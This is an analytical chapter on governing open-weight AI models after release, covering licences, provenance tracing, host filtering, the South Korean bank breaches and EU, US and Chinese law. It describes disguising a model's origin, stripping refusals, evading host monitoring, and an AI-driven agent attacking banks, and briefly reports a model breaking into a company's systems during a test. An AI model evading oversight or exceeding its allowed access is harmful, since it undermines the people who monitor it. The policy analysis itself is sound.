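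Licence restrictions seem to persist better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues scored how restrictive each package's licence was on PyPI, the main collection of packages for the programming language Python. For chains that started from packages with the strictest licences, the average score fell from 1 to 0.42 after two steps and then roughly levelled off. A package lists the packages it needs, so a program can look up all their licences. A fine-tuned model contains its parent's weights in altered form, but those weights contain no reference to the parent's licence.

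Hugging Face could make uploaders declare a licence. In a simulation, Xu and colleagues assumed that the hub filled in 75% of the missing licences, using the terms of a model's ancestors where it could and otherwise treating the model as restricted. This moved the horizon from seven steps to about twenty. Requiring a declaration would make the records more complete, but real uploaders might just pick Apache 2.0 from the menu, even when it is the wrong licence for their model.

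### How Composer 2's origin came to light

Some modified models never appear on a hub. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular coding assistant, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each request. The model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl".

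Cursor quickly confirmed it, and a co-founder said that leaving it out of the announcement had been a mistake. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into its own training. Cursor later published a paper on its methods. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the company continued K2.5's pretraining on a large collection of code and then used reinforcement learning.

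Moonshot said that Cursor had used K2.5 through an authorised commercial arrangement with the host Fireworks, and that it was proud to have provided the foundation. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may have failed to meet the licence's attribution requirement, but this is hard to establish from outside because the arrangement with Fireworks may have had different terms. Under Moonshot's later K3 licence, anyone who uses the model through a "certified inference partner" no longer has to display its name.

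Fynn's discovery depended on an oversight. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. If an engineer had given the model a different internal name, Fynn would have learned nothing from the traffic. No one can know how many companies have been more careful.

Disclosure still mattered to Cursor because its $29.3 billion valuation depended partly on its reputation as a serious AI laboratory. Fynn's post reached 2.6 million views, and Cursor promised, without any court involvement, to name the base model next time. An anonymous user would have had no such reputation to protect.

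### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

A licence is easiest to enforce if copyright protects the weights. Copyright forbids copying a work without permission, so someone who ignores the licence's conditions may be infringing even if they never signed anything. In 2008 a US appeals court allowed the owner of open-source software to enforce the software's licence on this basis.

It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Copyright generally requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights automatically. But people choose the data, design the model and decide how to train it, and a court might consider that enough human authorship. Chae and colleagues report no settled precedent but think weights are probably not protected. Copyright can still protect the code and documentation that accompany a model, and Moonshot's licence covers both, but a competent host could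 write its own code.

Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which normally binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "I accept" at a gated download has probably agreed, but someone who gets the files from a friend may not have. American courts have tended to doubt that merely linking to the terms is enough to form an agreement. Redrafting the licence to cover "other rights", as Chae and colleagues suggest, helps only if the developer has such rights.

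Even a valid licence term needs someone with both the right and the desire to enforce it. The developer usually has the right. If a man uses Stable Diffusion to make degrading images of a colleague, he breaks its licence, but she generally can't sue him for breaking it because she is not a party to it. She would have to use other laws, such as harassment or privacy law. Hugging Face can't normally sue over another company's licence either, though it can remove a model under its own rules. The developer could sue, but it would first have to learn about the images and identify the man, and would gain little money from winning.

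A cloud company that sells K3 without an agreement is a much easier target for enforcement. It advertises the service under its own name, it has money to pay damages, and Moonshot loses revenue for as long as the breach continues. The company's customers may also ask for proof that it has the necessary rights. Even if its lawyers doubt that copyright covers weights, an agreement could be cheaper than litigating the question.

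Terms therefore have a limited effect on how a model is used. They can determine who pays, whose name appears on a product and what an established company is willing to offer. The people most likely to use a model for fraud or abuse have already decided to break more serious rules, and most do so in private. A use policy might still influence someone who is unsure whether a use is acceptable, or give a company's engineers a reason to refuse a manager's request.

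### Recognising a model's ancestor

Better ways of tracing models could help with the breaches that are hard to see. If an investigator can obtain the suspect's weights, the simplest method is to compare them with those of the possible parent. One common measure treats each set of weights as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of each list. Identical weights score 1 and unrelated weights score close to 0, typically within a few ten-thousandths for a block of 16 million random weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights by 1% of their overall size in a random direction, the score is still about 0.99995. Even a change as large as the original weights would leave it at about 0.71, so ordinary fine-tuning should be easy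 to trace.

Deliberate disguise is harder to deal with. Somebody can reorder the neurons in a layer and adjust the next layer to match, so that the model gives exactly the same answers but a position-by-position comparison of weights makes it look unrelated to the original. An investigator can try to match up the neurons first, but the other side can add further disguises. Comparing weights also fails against distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's answers, because the two models need not have any weights in common.

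When the suspect model runs on a company's server, an investigator can usually see only its answers. The original developer can prepare for this by planting a mark, for example by training the model to answer a secret, meaningless phrase with a particular string of words. If another company's product gives the same answer, coincidence is very unlikely. Extensive retraining might erase the mark, just as it can erase refusals, even if the modifier doesn't know the phrase and can't target it directly. A filter could also block the telltale answer. Using the phrase as public evidence reveals it, so the developer would need to plant several marks.

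We have little reason to be very confident that these methods will work against someone trying to defeat them. Xu and colleagues describe signatures embedded in weights, and official registers of which model came from which, as "technically nascent". Two models may also give similar answers because their developers used similar data, which could lead to false accusations.

Tracing could nevertheless improve records on hubs, where most uploaders have no reason to disguise a model's origin and just leave the parent field blank. Hugging Face already holds the files, so it could compare each new upload with the most popular base models and fill in a missing parent. That would not have exposed Composer 2's origin, because Cursor kept the modified weights private. To trace it, Moonshot would have needed to plant a mark in K2.5 before release, and the mark would have had to survive Cursor's training,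 which by Cursor's account used about three times as much computing as the original model.

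## Companies that run open models for others

Hidden marks and registers help people find out what happened to a copy after it left its developer. A host has an easier task than a developer or a hub because it keeps its copy on its own machines and every request passes through them.

### From request to answer

Each request to the host includes an account key. The host's software looks up the key and can reject the request if the host has closed the account or the account has used up its allowance. It can then pass the text through a filter, often a small model that recognises requests for things like malware. If the request gets through, the host can add its own standing instructions before sending it to the model. A second filter can check the answer before the customer sees it, and the host can keep a record of the exchange. The host can also label its output as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues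 point out that people who run the weights themselves can leave this label out.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that published weights are of little use to people who lack the machines, skills and software to run them. A hosted service supplies all of these, and its operator can check who the users are, limit their requests and block any of them at any time.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can change what users see without changing the weights. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek's official app for its open-weight model R1 uses filters on the company's servers to monitor prompts and answers. When a conversation turns to the 1989 Tiananmen protests or Taiwan's political status, the filters may cut the answer off or overwrite it. DeepSeek trained R1, but running these filters doesn't require the ability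 to train a model.

A company that runs an open model for others can decide who uses it, refuse whole categories of request and switch the service off. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that control requires the capacity to train. The company can also replace a faulty model with a repaired one for all its customers at once. It has less control over how the model behaves, because filters can block bad answers but not improve them. If the model writes poor Icelandic, the company needs a better model or someone who can train this one.

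### Deciding whom to stop

When abuse is rare, most of the requests a filter flags are innocent. Suppose a host gets 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 come from criminals. Its filter catches 95% of the criminal requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 950 criminal requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many customers, and reading them all would take a very large staff.

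Accounts make this much easier because the host can count flags per customer. An innocent customer who sends 100 requests should get about one flag. If the filter's errors were independent, the chance of getting ten or more would be below one in ten million, and the host could concentrate on the few accounts with many flags. In practice, the errors cluster in certain accounts. A firm that tests banks' security with their permission, for example, will be flagged repeatedly, and its requests may look just like a thief's.

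To tell the two apart, the host has to know who its customer is. An email address is of little use for this, as on a hub. A payment card is harder to replace, although criminals do use stolen ones. A host could ask only the customers who want to do this kind of work for company documents and the bank's written permission, which would cost far less than vetting everybody. A hub can't easily do the same, because it doesn't know which downloaders will attack banks.

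Hosts also restrict use for reasons that have little to do with public safety. Databricks' terms for Kimi models show that it wants to keep customers from building competitors. Alibaba's service seems to apply political limits. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, reports that Qwen3 Max returned error messages to sensitive prompts, which suggests that a server rejected them before they reached the model. Alibaba keeps that model's weights private, but the same filter would work on an open model.

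| Service | What it restricts | Means | What the customer notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks, for Kimi models | Building a competing product | A term in the contract | Nothing, unless Databricks finds out and acts |
| DeepSeek's app, for R1 | Politically sensitive topics | Filters on prompts and answers | The answer stops or changes |
| Alibaba's service, for Qwen3 Max | Politically sensitive prompts | Apparently a filter in front of the model | An error message |

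None of these three restrictions would stop a fraudster or a hacker, but the two political restrictions show that a host can check traffic on a very large service when it has a strong enough reason.

### The same weights at different hosts

The same open model can behave differently depending on which company hosts it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined hosted versions of open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, and concluded that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer gets. Hosts set their own prices, safety filters and limits on document length. They also choose how much to compress the weights, and compression can make the answers worse.

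Govrin claims in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* that identical GLM weights showed a 15-point difference in behaviour between two hosts because their filters differed. Govrin names neither the hosts nor a study, and does not describe the test. The claim is plausible, but different compression or different standing instructions could have the same effect. Chance could also easily explain a gap of 15 percentage points on a test with 40 questions, though almost certainly not on one with 1,000.

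Anyone with the hardware can run an open model's published weights, send the same prompts to their own copy and to each host, and see where the answers differ. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so they have trouble telling whether a behavior comes from a filter or from training.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that a filter on a provider's servers affects only that provider's service, whereas a restriction in the weights is present in every copy. DeepSeek uses both with R1. A customer who moves from DeepSeek's app to an American host escapes DeepSeek's filters, but the model may still give evasive or party-line answers about Tiananmen because of how DeepSeek trained it. Removing that tendency requires changing the weights, which independent groups have done without retraining R1 from scratch.

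### Why the largest models send people to hosts

Hosts can govern only the people who need them, and that depends largely on how much memory a model takes up. A computer has to store every weight, and the number of bits it uses for each one determines the total:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Compressing them to 4 bits, a process called quantisation, cuts the memory they need to a quarter. The specialised chips in data centres commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the minimum number of chips that could hold the weights is their size in gigabytes divided by 80, rounded up.

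| Model size | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1, or a laptop |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1) | 810 GB | 203 GB | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 7 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Real systems need more than this, because the model also has to store intermediate results for the text it is working on. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that these results take up another 123 gigabytes for the longest text Llama 3.1 accepts. At 16 bits per weight, the model then needs 12 chips, which cost about $300,000 in early 2025, excluding servers, electricity and staff.

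For most people, a hosted service is much cheaper than running a model themselves. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips for running DeepSeek's V3 model cost at least $256,000, while DeepSeek charged $1.10 for a million tokens of output. At that rate, $256,000 would have bought about 233 billion tokens, enough to give 1,000 employees 20,000 tokens of answers each per day for 32 years. Including charges for input would shorten this period, and including the running costs of an organisation's own machines would lengthen it. A host can charge so little partly because it keeps its chips busy with many customers' requests at once.

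Running the largest open models takes a lot of computing and expertise, but a host does this work for anyone with an account. A model's size therefore protects the public only if hosts refuse to serve people who would misuse it. Tse and colleagues infer from the computing and expertise required that misuse of these models will be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, but this assumes that all attackers must run the models themselves.

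Determined users also have several ways to avoid hosts:

- They can compress the model, as the table shows, and accept somewhat worse answers.
- They can choose a smaller one. DeepSeek published a version of its R1 reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, which runs on a personal computer.
- They can keep most of a large model in a computer's ordinary memory or on its disk, if they are willing to wait a long time for each answer.
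- They can rent the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, eight chips cost $384 a day, which a criminal gang could easily afford for a week.

A company that rents out machines knows who pays for them and can cut a customer off, but it doesn't normally monitor what the customer's programs do. Its control over how models are used is therefore somewhere between a host's and a hub's.

As chips get cheaper, more people can afford to run open models privately, including criminals with a fixed budget. But hosts buy the same chips and can lower their own prices, so ordinary customers may have no more reason to stop using them than before.

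The share of open-model use that goes through hosts is hard to estimate. OpenRouter's figures cover only requests made through its own service, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* warns against reading its sample as market shares. Download counts are no better a guide, because one download might serve a million people while another is never used. After a seven-month investigation of Chinese models with another House committee, the US House Homeland Security Committee found in November 2026 that American companies use these models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Hosts probably handle most use of the very largest models, but outsiders can't really know what share they handle for models that fit on a laptop.

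### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several South Korean banks and other financial companies. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the breaches exposed personal data, including incomes and borrowing histories, of at least 68,000 people. Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of the victims and Yegaram Savings Bank for 40,000.

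On 7 October the American security firm CrowdStrike published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that searches computer systems for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. ARTEX relies on a language model, which in this copy was mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can work with other companies' models. News reports that the attacker "used Claude" are ambiguous because some of the Claude Code sessions ran on a different model.

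A host could probably have seen the attack described in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which quotes CrowdStrike's assessment that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek" through what was likely a reseller, a business that buys access to models and sells it on. If so, the model was running on somebody else's machines, and at least two companies, the reseller and the host, handled the attacker's requests. The reseller could connect the requests to a customer. The host could read them too, but they would have arrived under the reseller's account, mixed with requests from its other customers.

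The requests would have been easier to see than to recognise as an attack. ARTEX's developer says it was meant for security testing, and a single request from it may look the same whether or not the bank has agreed to the test. A series of requests is more revealing, because few customers would have a legitimate reason to probe several Korean banks within a couple of weeks. A reseller that noticed such a series could have asked for proof of permission. It is unclear whether the reseller or the host kept records or examined them. CrowdStrike's evidence came from the attacker's servers, where anyone on the internet could open folders of chat histories and settings.

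It is much less certain that a host could have stopped the attack. The attacker already had two other models available, so losing DeepSeek might have caused only a short delay. GLM-5.3's weights are public, and at 4 bits per weight they would fit on five rented chips. Interrupting the attack for long would have required several companies to act, or the attacker to give up easily.

This attacker was careless, though, and ordinary checks work best on careless people. The attacker left the folders open and also asked for help writing a CV, supplying an age, a university and a home town in Guangdong. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that the age did not match a date of birth given earlier, and that CrowdStrike could not confirm whose details they were. A reseller that had checked its customer's identity might have been able to confirm this.

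The House committees call South Korea "an early warning" about Chinese open-weight models. The case is at least as much a warning about resellers, since the attacker apparently used DeepSeek as a service and did not need its weights. ARTEX could not be recalled. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), ARTEX's developer stopped releasing public versions and its GitHub page disappeared, but Bot Mutiny reports that English and Korean programs derived from its code were still available.

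### Privacy, lax competitors and foreign hosts

A host that monitors for criminal use has to monitor all its customers. Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance among the concerns about hosted models, especially when customers enter confidential material. A hospital may reasonably refuse to let another company store its patients' notes. The host could run its filters automatically, delete the text at once and keep only a record of how many times each account was flagged. It could still spot accounts that were flagged unusually often, but its staff could no longer check whether the flags were right, and police investigating a bank breach would find very little.

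Filtering also raises a deeper worry about censorship, which deleting records doesn't address. A host can filter out questions about Tiananmen in the same way as requests for malware, and a government that can order it to block malware requests can order it to block those questions too. Open weights offer some protection because customers can move to a host in another country or run the model themselves, but criminals can also do this.

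Competition makes this worse, because customers may need little more than a new address and account key to move to another host that offers the same weights. A strict host therefore risks losing customers to a lax one. Criminals are few and may pay with stolen cards, so the host would lose much less business from them than from the innocent customers behind the 100,000 false flags. This gives it good reason to keep its filters narrow. Large companies may prefer a host with a good reputation, but a reseller with anonymous customers has little reputation to lose.

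Hosts could share lists of customers they have banned, although one host's mistake might then get an innocent firm banned by every host. A developer could also demand minimum checks in the agreements it signs with large hosts, such as those Moonshot requires for Kimi K3. Some proposals would make hosts liable for some misuse, which would make lax checks more costly, at least for hosts within reach of a court.

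Many companies that run open models for others are beyond the reach of regulators in the country under attack. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker's main server was in Hong Kong, and CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker. South Korea can fine a host that does business there, but it has little power over a foreign reseller. Blocking the reseller's website in Seoul would not have affected an attacker in Guangdong, so South Korea would have needed help from the authorities where the reseller operated. The Korean authorities could, however, order financial companies to inspect every system that outsiders could reach for missing or inadequate access controls. Fixing those controls makes a break-in harder regardless of which model the attacker uses or where it runs.

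## What the law asks of hubs, hosts and modifiers

South Korea had little power over a reseller abroad, and every government has the same difficulty with companies outside its borders. Within their borders, governments have chosen very different rules. The European Union gives separate duties to developers, hubs, hosts and some modifiers. The United States has mostly restricted what its own agencies buy, while China supervises companies that offer AI services to the public. Özcan and colleagues compared these approaches, along with Britain's, and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should publish an advanced model.

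### European duties for hubs and hosts

Two EU laws matter most once a model is public. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for those who supply AI models and systems. The Digital Services Act applies to websites that store and publish what their users upload, including model hubs.

The AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market. A developer who uploads a model to Hugging Face remains its provider, and Hugging Face doesn't become one by storing the files. The Act also places duties on "distributors", but these concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the deadlines for those systems.

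A hub's main duties therefore come from the Digital Services Act. It must let anyone report illegal material. It isn't liable for illegal uploads it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it learns of one and doesn't remove it promptly. All but the smallest platforms must also warn and then suspend users who frequently upload plainly illegal material. Every year they must publish how many reports they received, what action they took and how long it took them. Outsiders could use such figures to answer some of their questions about Hugging Face, but not to find out how many people downloaded a model before it was removed.

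The same law bars governments from requiring a platform to monitor everything its users upload. France could order Hugging Face to remove a particular illegal model, but not to check all three million of its models for illegal ones. A language model is not illegal just because it no longer refuses requests, so the hub may be free to keep one even after a complaint.

A host that runs an open model behind its own chat service is the provider of that service, even if Moonshot or Z.ai trained the model. It must, for example, tell people they are dealing with a machine. It would also struggle to claim the protection that hubs have for other people's uploads, because its own computers produce the answers.

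### The exemption for open models

The provider of a general-purpose model normally has four basic duties under the AI Act. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the model as open source is exempt from the first two.

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the exemption requires a licence that lets people obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without commercial restrictions. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data in return for access for any reason other than security. A developer that asks downloaders who they are can therefore stay exempt if the purpose is to keep a dangerous model from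 criminals, but not if the purpose is marketing.

A model under Apache 2.0 would meet the licence condition. Kimi K3 probably would not, because its licence restricts large hosts.

The exemption also does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Training the invented model with 30 billion parameters took 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the threshold, so it could qualify for the exemption.

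The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the model were open-weight, the provider could do little more than delete its own listing.

### The ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Nobody may place such a system on the market, put it into service or use it, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The Act generally exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo would more likely be dealt with under criminal law.

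The law is easier to apply to a website that advertises itself as a tool for undressing people than to a general photo editor. Most of the editing models that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face removed a person's clothes when asked, but they are also useful for restoring old photographs. Regulators and courts have not had time to settle such cases, but anyone who offers an editor like this to Europeans would be unwise to run it without a filter.

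The ban applies to systems, and a file of weights is only part of one. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the change through Parliament, calls it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". A Space is much like an app but an adapter is not, so the celebrity models that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face may well fall outside the ban as long as they are only files.

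For Spaces, the ban strengthens the hub's existing duties. Hugging Face could previously treat a complaint about an undressing tool as a matter of its own content policy. Now it may also learn of something illegal from the complaint, and it risks liability if it does nothing. That risk could have more effect than the fines, since many Spaces creators are anonymous and have little money, unlike Hugging Face.

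### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 limit when someone who modifies a model, such as a hospital that fine-tunes one, becomes a provider responsible for documenting it under the AI Act. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The figure isn't in the Act, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

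For the invented model, the line is

(2.7 × 10^24) ÷ 3 = 9 × 10^23 operations

The light fine-tuning run in the earlier estimate took 1.8 × 10^18 operations. It could change how readily the model refuses requests, but a modifier would have to use about 500,000 times as much training compute to reach the threshold.

A second threshold applies to modifiers who don't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives it as a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The invented model is in the second group, so its fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

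| Further training of the invented model | Operations | Share of the normal line | Share of the fallback line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^18 | 0.0002% | 0.005% |
| 100 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^22 | 2% | 54% |
| 200 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10^22 | 4% | 108% |
| 5 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^23 | 100% | 2,700% |

A modifier can take on legal duties because the original developer did not publish its training figures. A research institute that trained the model on another 200 billion tokens would be just above the fallback threshold, which applies when those figures are unpublished, but far below the normal one. Computing for that run would cost about $50,000 at the prices used earlier, whereas reaching the normal threshold would cost $1.25 million.

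Those duties are at least narrow. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a modifier who becomes a provider is responsible only for the modification. The institute would have to document the 200 billion tokens it used but not the original 15 trillion. Orrick adds that the one-third test never applies to the original developer, because its later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Z.ai therefore remains responsible for GLM-5.3, however little computing it used to give the base model strong hacking abilities.

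By contrast, Cursor's training of Composer 2 was about nine times the threshold, according to the company's own figures.

### Whether computing measures control

A rule based on the amount of computing used is easier to apply than one based on whether a model's capabilities have changed "significantly". An engineer can calculate the amount from a few records before release, whereas experts could argue for months about capabilities. The rule also exempts people who could not handle the paperwork, while a company that can spend $1.25 million on chips can probably afford a lawyer to help it comply.

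But training compute is a poor measure of who controls a model's behaviour. Merging two models requires no training, and removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic 2,200 chip-hours. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, about a thousandth of the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk.

Because the one-third threshold is only indicative, the Commission could argue that removing a powerful model's refusals significantly increases its systemic risk. That reading is reasonable, but it would remove the rule's main advantage, which is that modifiers can tell in advance whether it applies to them.

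A relative threshold also rises with the computing used to train the original. Someone who spends 10^24 operations modifying the invented model becomes a provider, while someone who spends the same on a model that took 10^25 does not. The largest models can therefore be modified with the most computing before the rule applies, even though a harmful change to them could matter most. The rule can also miss a series of changes. If four organisations modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original computing, together they use more than the developer did, but none of them reaches the threshold.

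Regulators could add a second test based on refusal rates. Anyone who publishes a modified version of a highly capable model would have to report a large fall in refusals, even an accidental one. An anonymous uploader would ignore the requirement, but a hub could run the same test on popular uploads itself. Regulators could still use the computing threshold to decide who must write extensive documentation, since it is a fair guide to who can afford to.

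### America's dispute over Kimi K3

American law requires much less of distributors. A federal statute generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Another, the Take It Down Act of 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but it doesn't cover the models that produced them. The dispute in 2026 was mainly about whether Americans should be able to use Chinese models.

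Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July, which gave American officials eleven days to decide what to do. On 20 July, Uko (2026) reported renewed interest in a ban in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, and noted that downloadable weights could make one nearly impossible to enforce. A few days later Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of secretly training on American models' answers on a large scale. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that an official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions and "Entity List designations".

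These accusations concern theft and smuggling, so even if they are true, they are weak evidence that K3 is dangerous to use. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who both doubt that copying American models accounts for K3's performance.

The industry replied on 24 July with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but opposes prohibiting open weights. The signatories wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrow legal and commercial measures. They included Hugging Face, Amazon, Fireworks and Together, all of which would lose business if the government restricted what they could distribute. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they sell closed models. Anthropic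 did not sign, but SiliconANGLE reports that its chief executive denied ever advocating a ban.

Moonshot published the weights on schedule. In early September, the law professor Sharma wrote in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that the administration was reportedly still considering both Entity List action against Moonshot and an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. All the restrictions Congress had enacted worked through government purchasing.

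| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | Congress required it in December 2025 |
| Entity List restrictions on Z.ai | In force |
| Entity List restrictions or sanctions on Moonshot | Threatened in July, still under discussion in early September |
| Liability for American hosts of Chinese models | Still under discussion in early September |
| Bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Advanced in Congress by 6 September |
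| Barring Chinese models from federal contract work | Two House committees recommended it on 20 November |

The Entity List requires a licence to export American goods and technology to a listed company, but does not in itself forbid Americans to use what the company makes. Z.ai is on the list, and Americans still download its GLM models, which suggests that SiliconANGLE is wrong to describe a listing as effectively banning American companies from Chinese models unless they have a licence. A listing could hurt Moonshot by cutting it off from American chips, which would affect its next model more than K3.

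Treasury sanctions could have more effect on hosts. They would normally stop Americans from paying Moonshot or signing contracts with it. K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a contract with Moonshot, so Amazon could not offer the model without breaching the licence. Sanctions might barely affect a hospital that had downloaded the weights for internal use, since it would owe Moonshot nothing.

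The federal government also has a voluntary safety review for new models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently excludes open weights. He thinks this is a mistake, partly because Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 shortly after its closed predecessor had broken into an outside company's systems during a test. A developer can test a model the same way whether or not it later publishes the weights, and the test comes before publication, when the developer can still withhold them.

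### The House committees' report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their joint report on 20 November. It compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The Homeland Security Committee thinks models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, rename it and build it into products without saying where it came from.

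*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes several of the report's twelve recommendations. The committees want the government to support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically and set a standard for documenting where models come from. They also want companies to list the models inside their products in an "AI bill of materials". They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. These proposals bind nobody unless Congress or the administration adopts them.

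The bill of materials is sensible because spending records reveal little about the use of free models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models without paying any of their developers. But a company could honestly omit a Chinese ancestor from its list if it builds on a model whose uploader left the parent field blank. The government would have to check some of the lists by comparing weights, which is practical when a supplier wants a federal contract and can be required to provide its model's weights.

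A ban on Chinese models in contract work could also affect private customers. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and supermarkets may remove a model from its product entirely rather than maintain two versions. The harm would depend on how good the American replacements were, and the committees themselves say no American model yet matches the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a general ban would weaken the incentive to build an American model that does, and would invite retaliation. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also rejects a general ban, but thinks it would be equally mistaken to ignore the national security risks.

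### China's rules for services and exports

China regulates hosts much more closely than model files. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through an API, whether or not they trained the model. Providers must stop illegal output, act against users who break the law and report both to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register. The rules don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

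In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks this system explains why Beijing has tolerated open releases. A dissident could run a model privately, but would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and watch what users post. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason for a crackdown.

The rules for hubs such as ModelScope are less developed. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in 2025, warns that flaws in an open model can spread to models built on it, but it is only guidance and carries no penalties. The government also wants these communities to grow, and the House committees cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Strict checks on every upload would make that harder.

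Liability for harm is also fairly mild. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that China's highest court holds the provider of a software-based generative AI service liable only if fault is proven. According to the court's commentary, developers and providers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous. A host might be at fault if it ignored obvious signs of a bank robbery, but perhaps not if a careful criminal deceived it.

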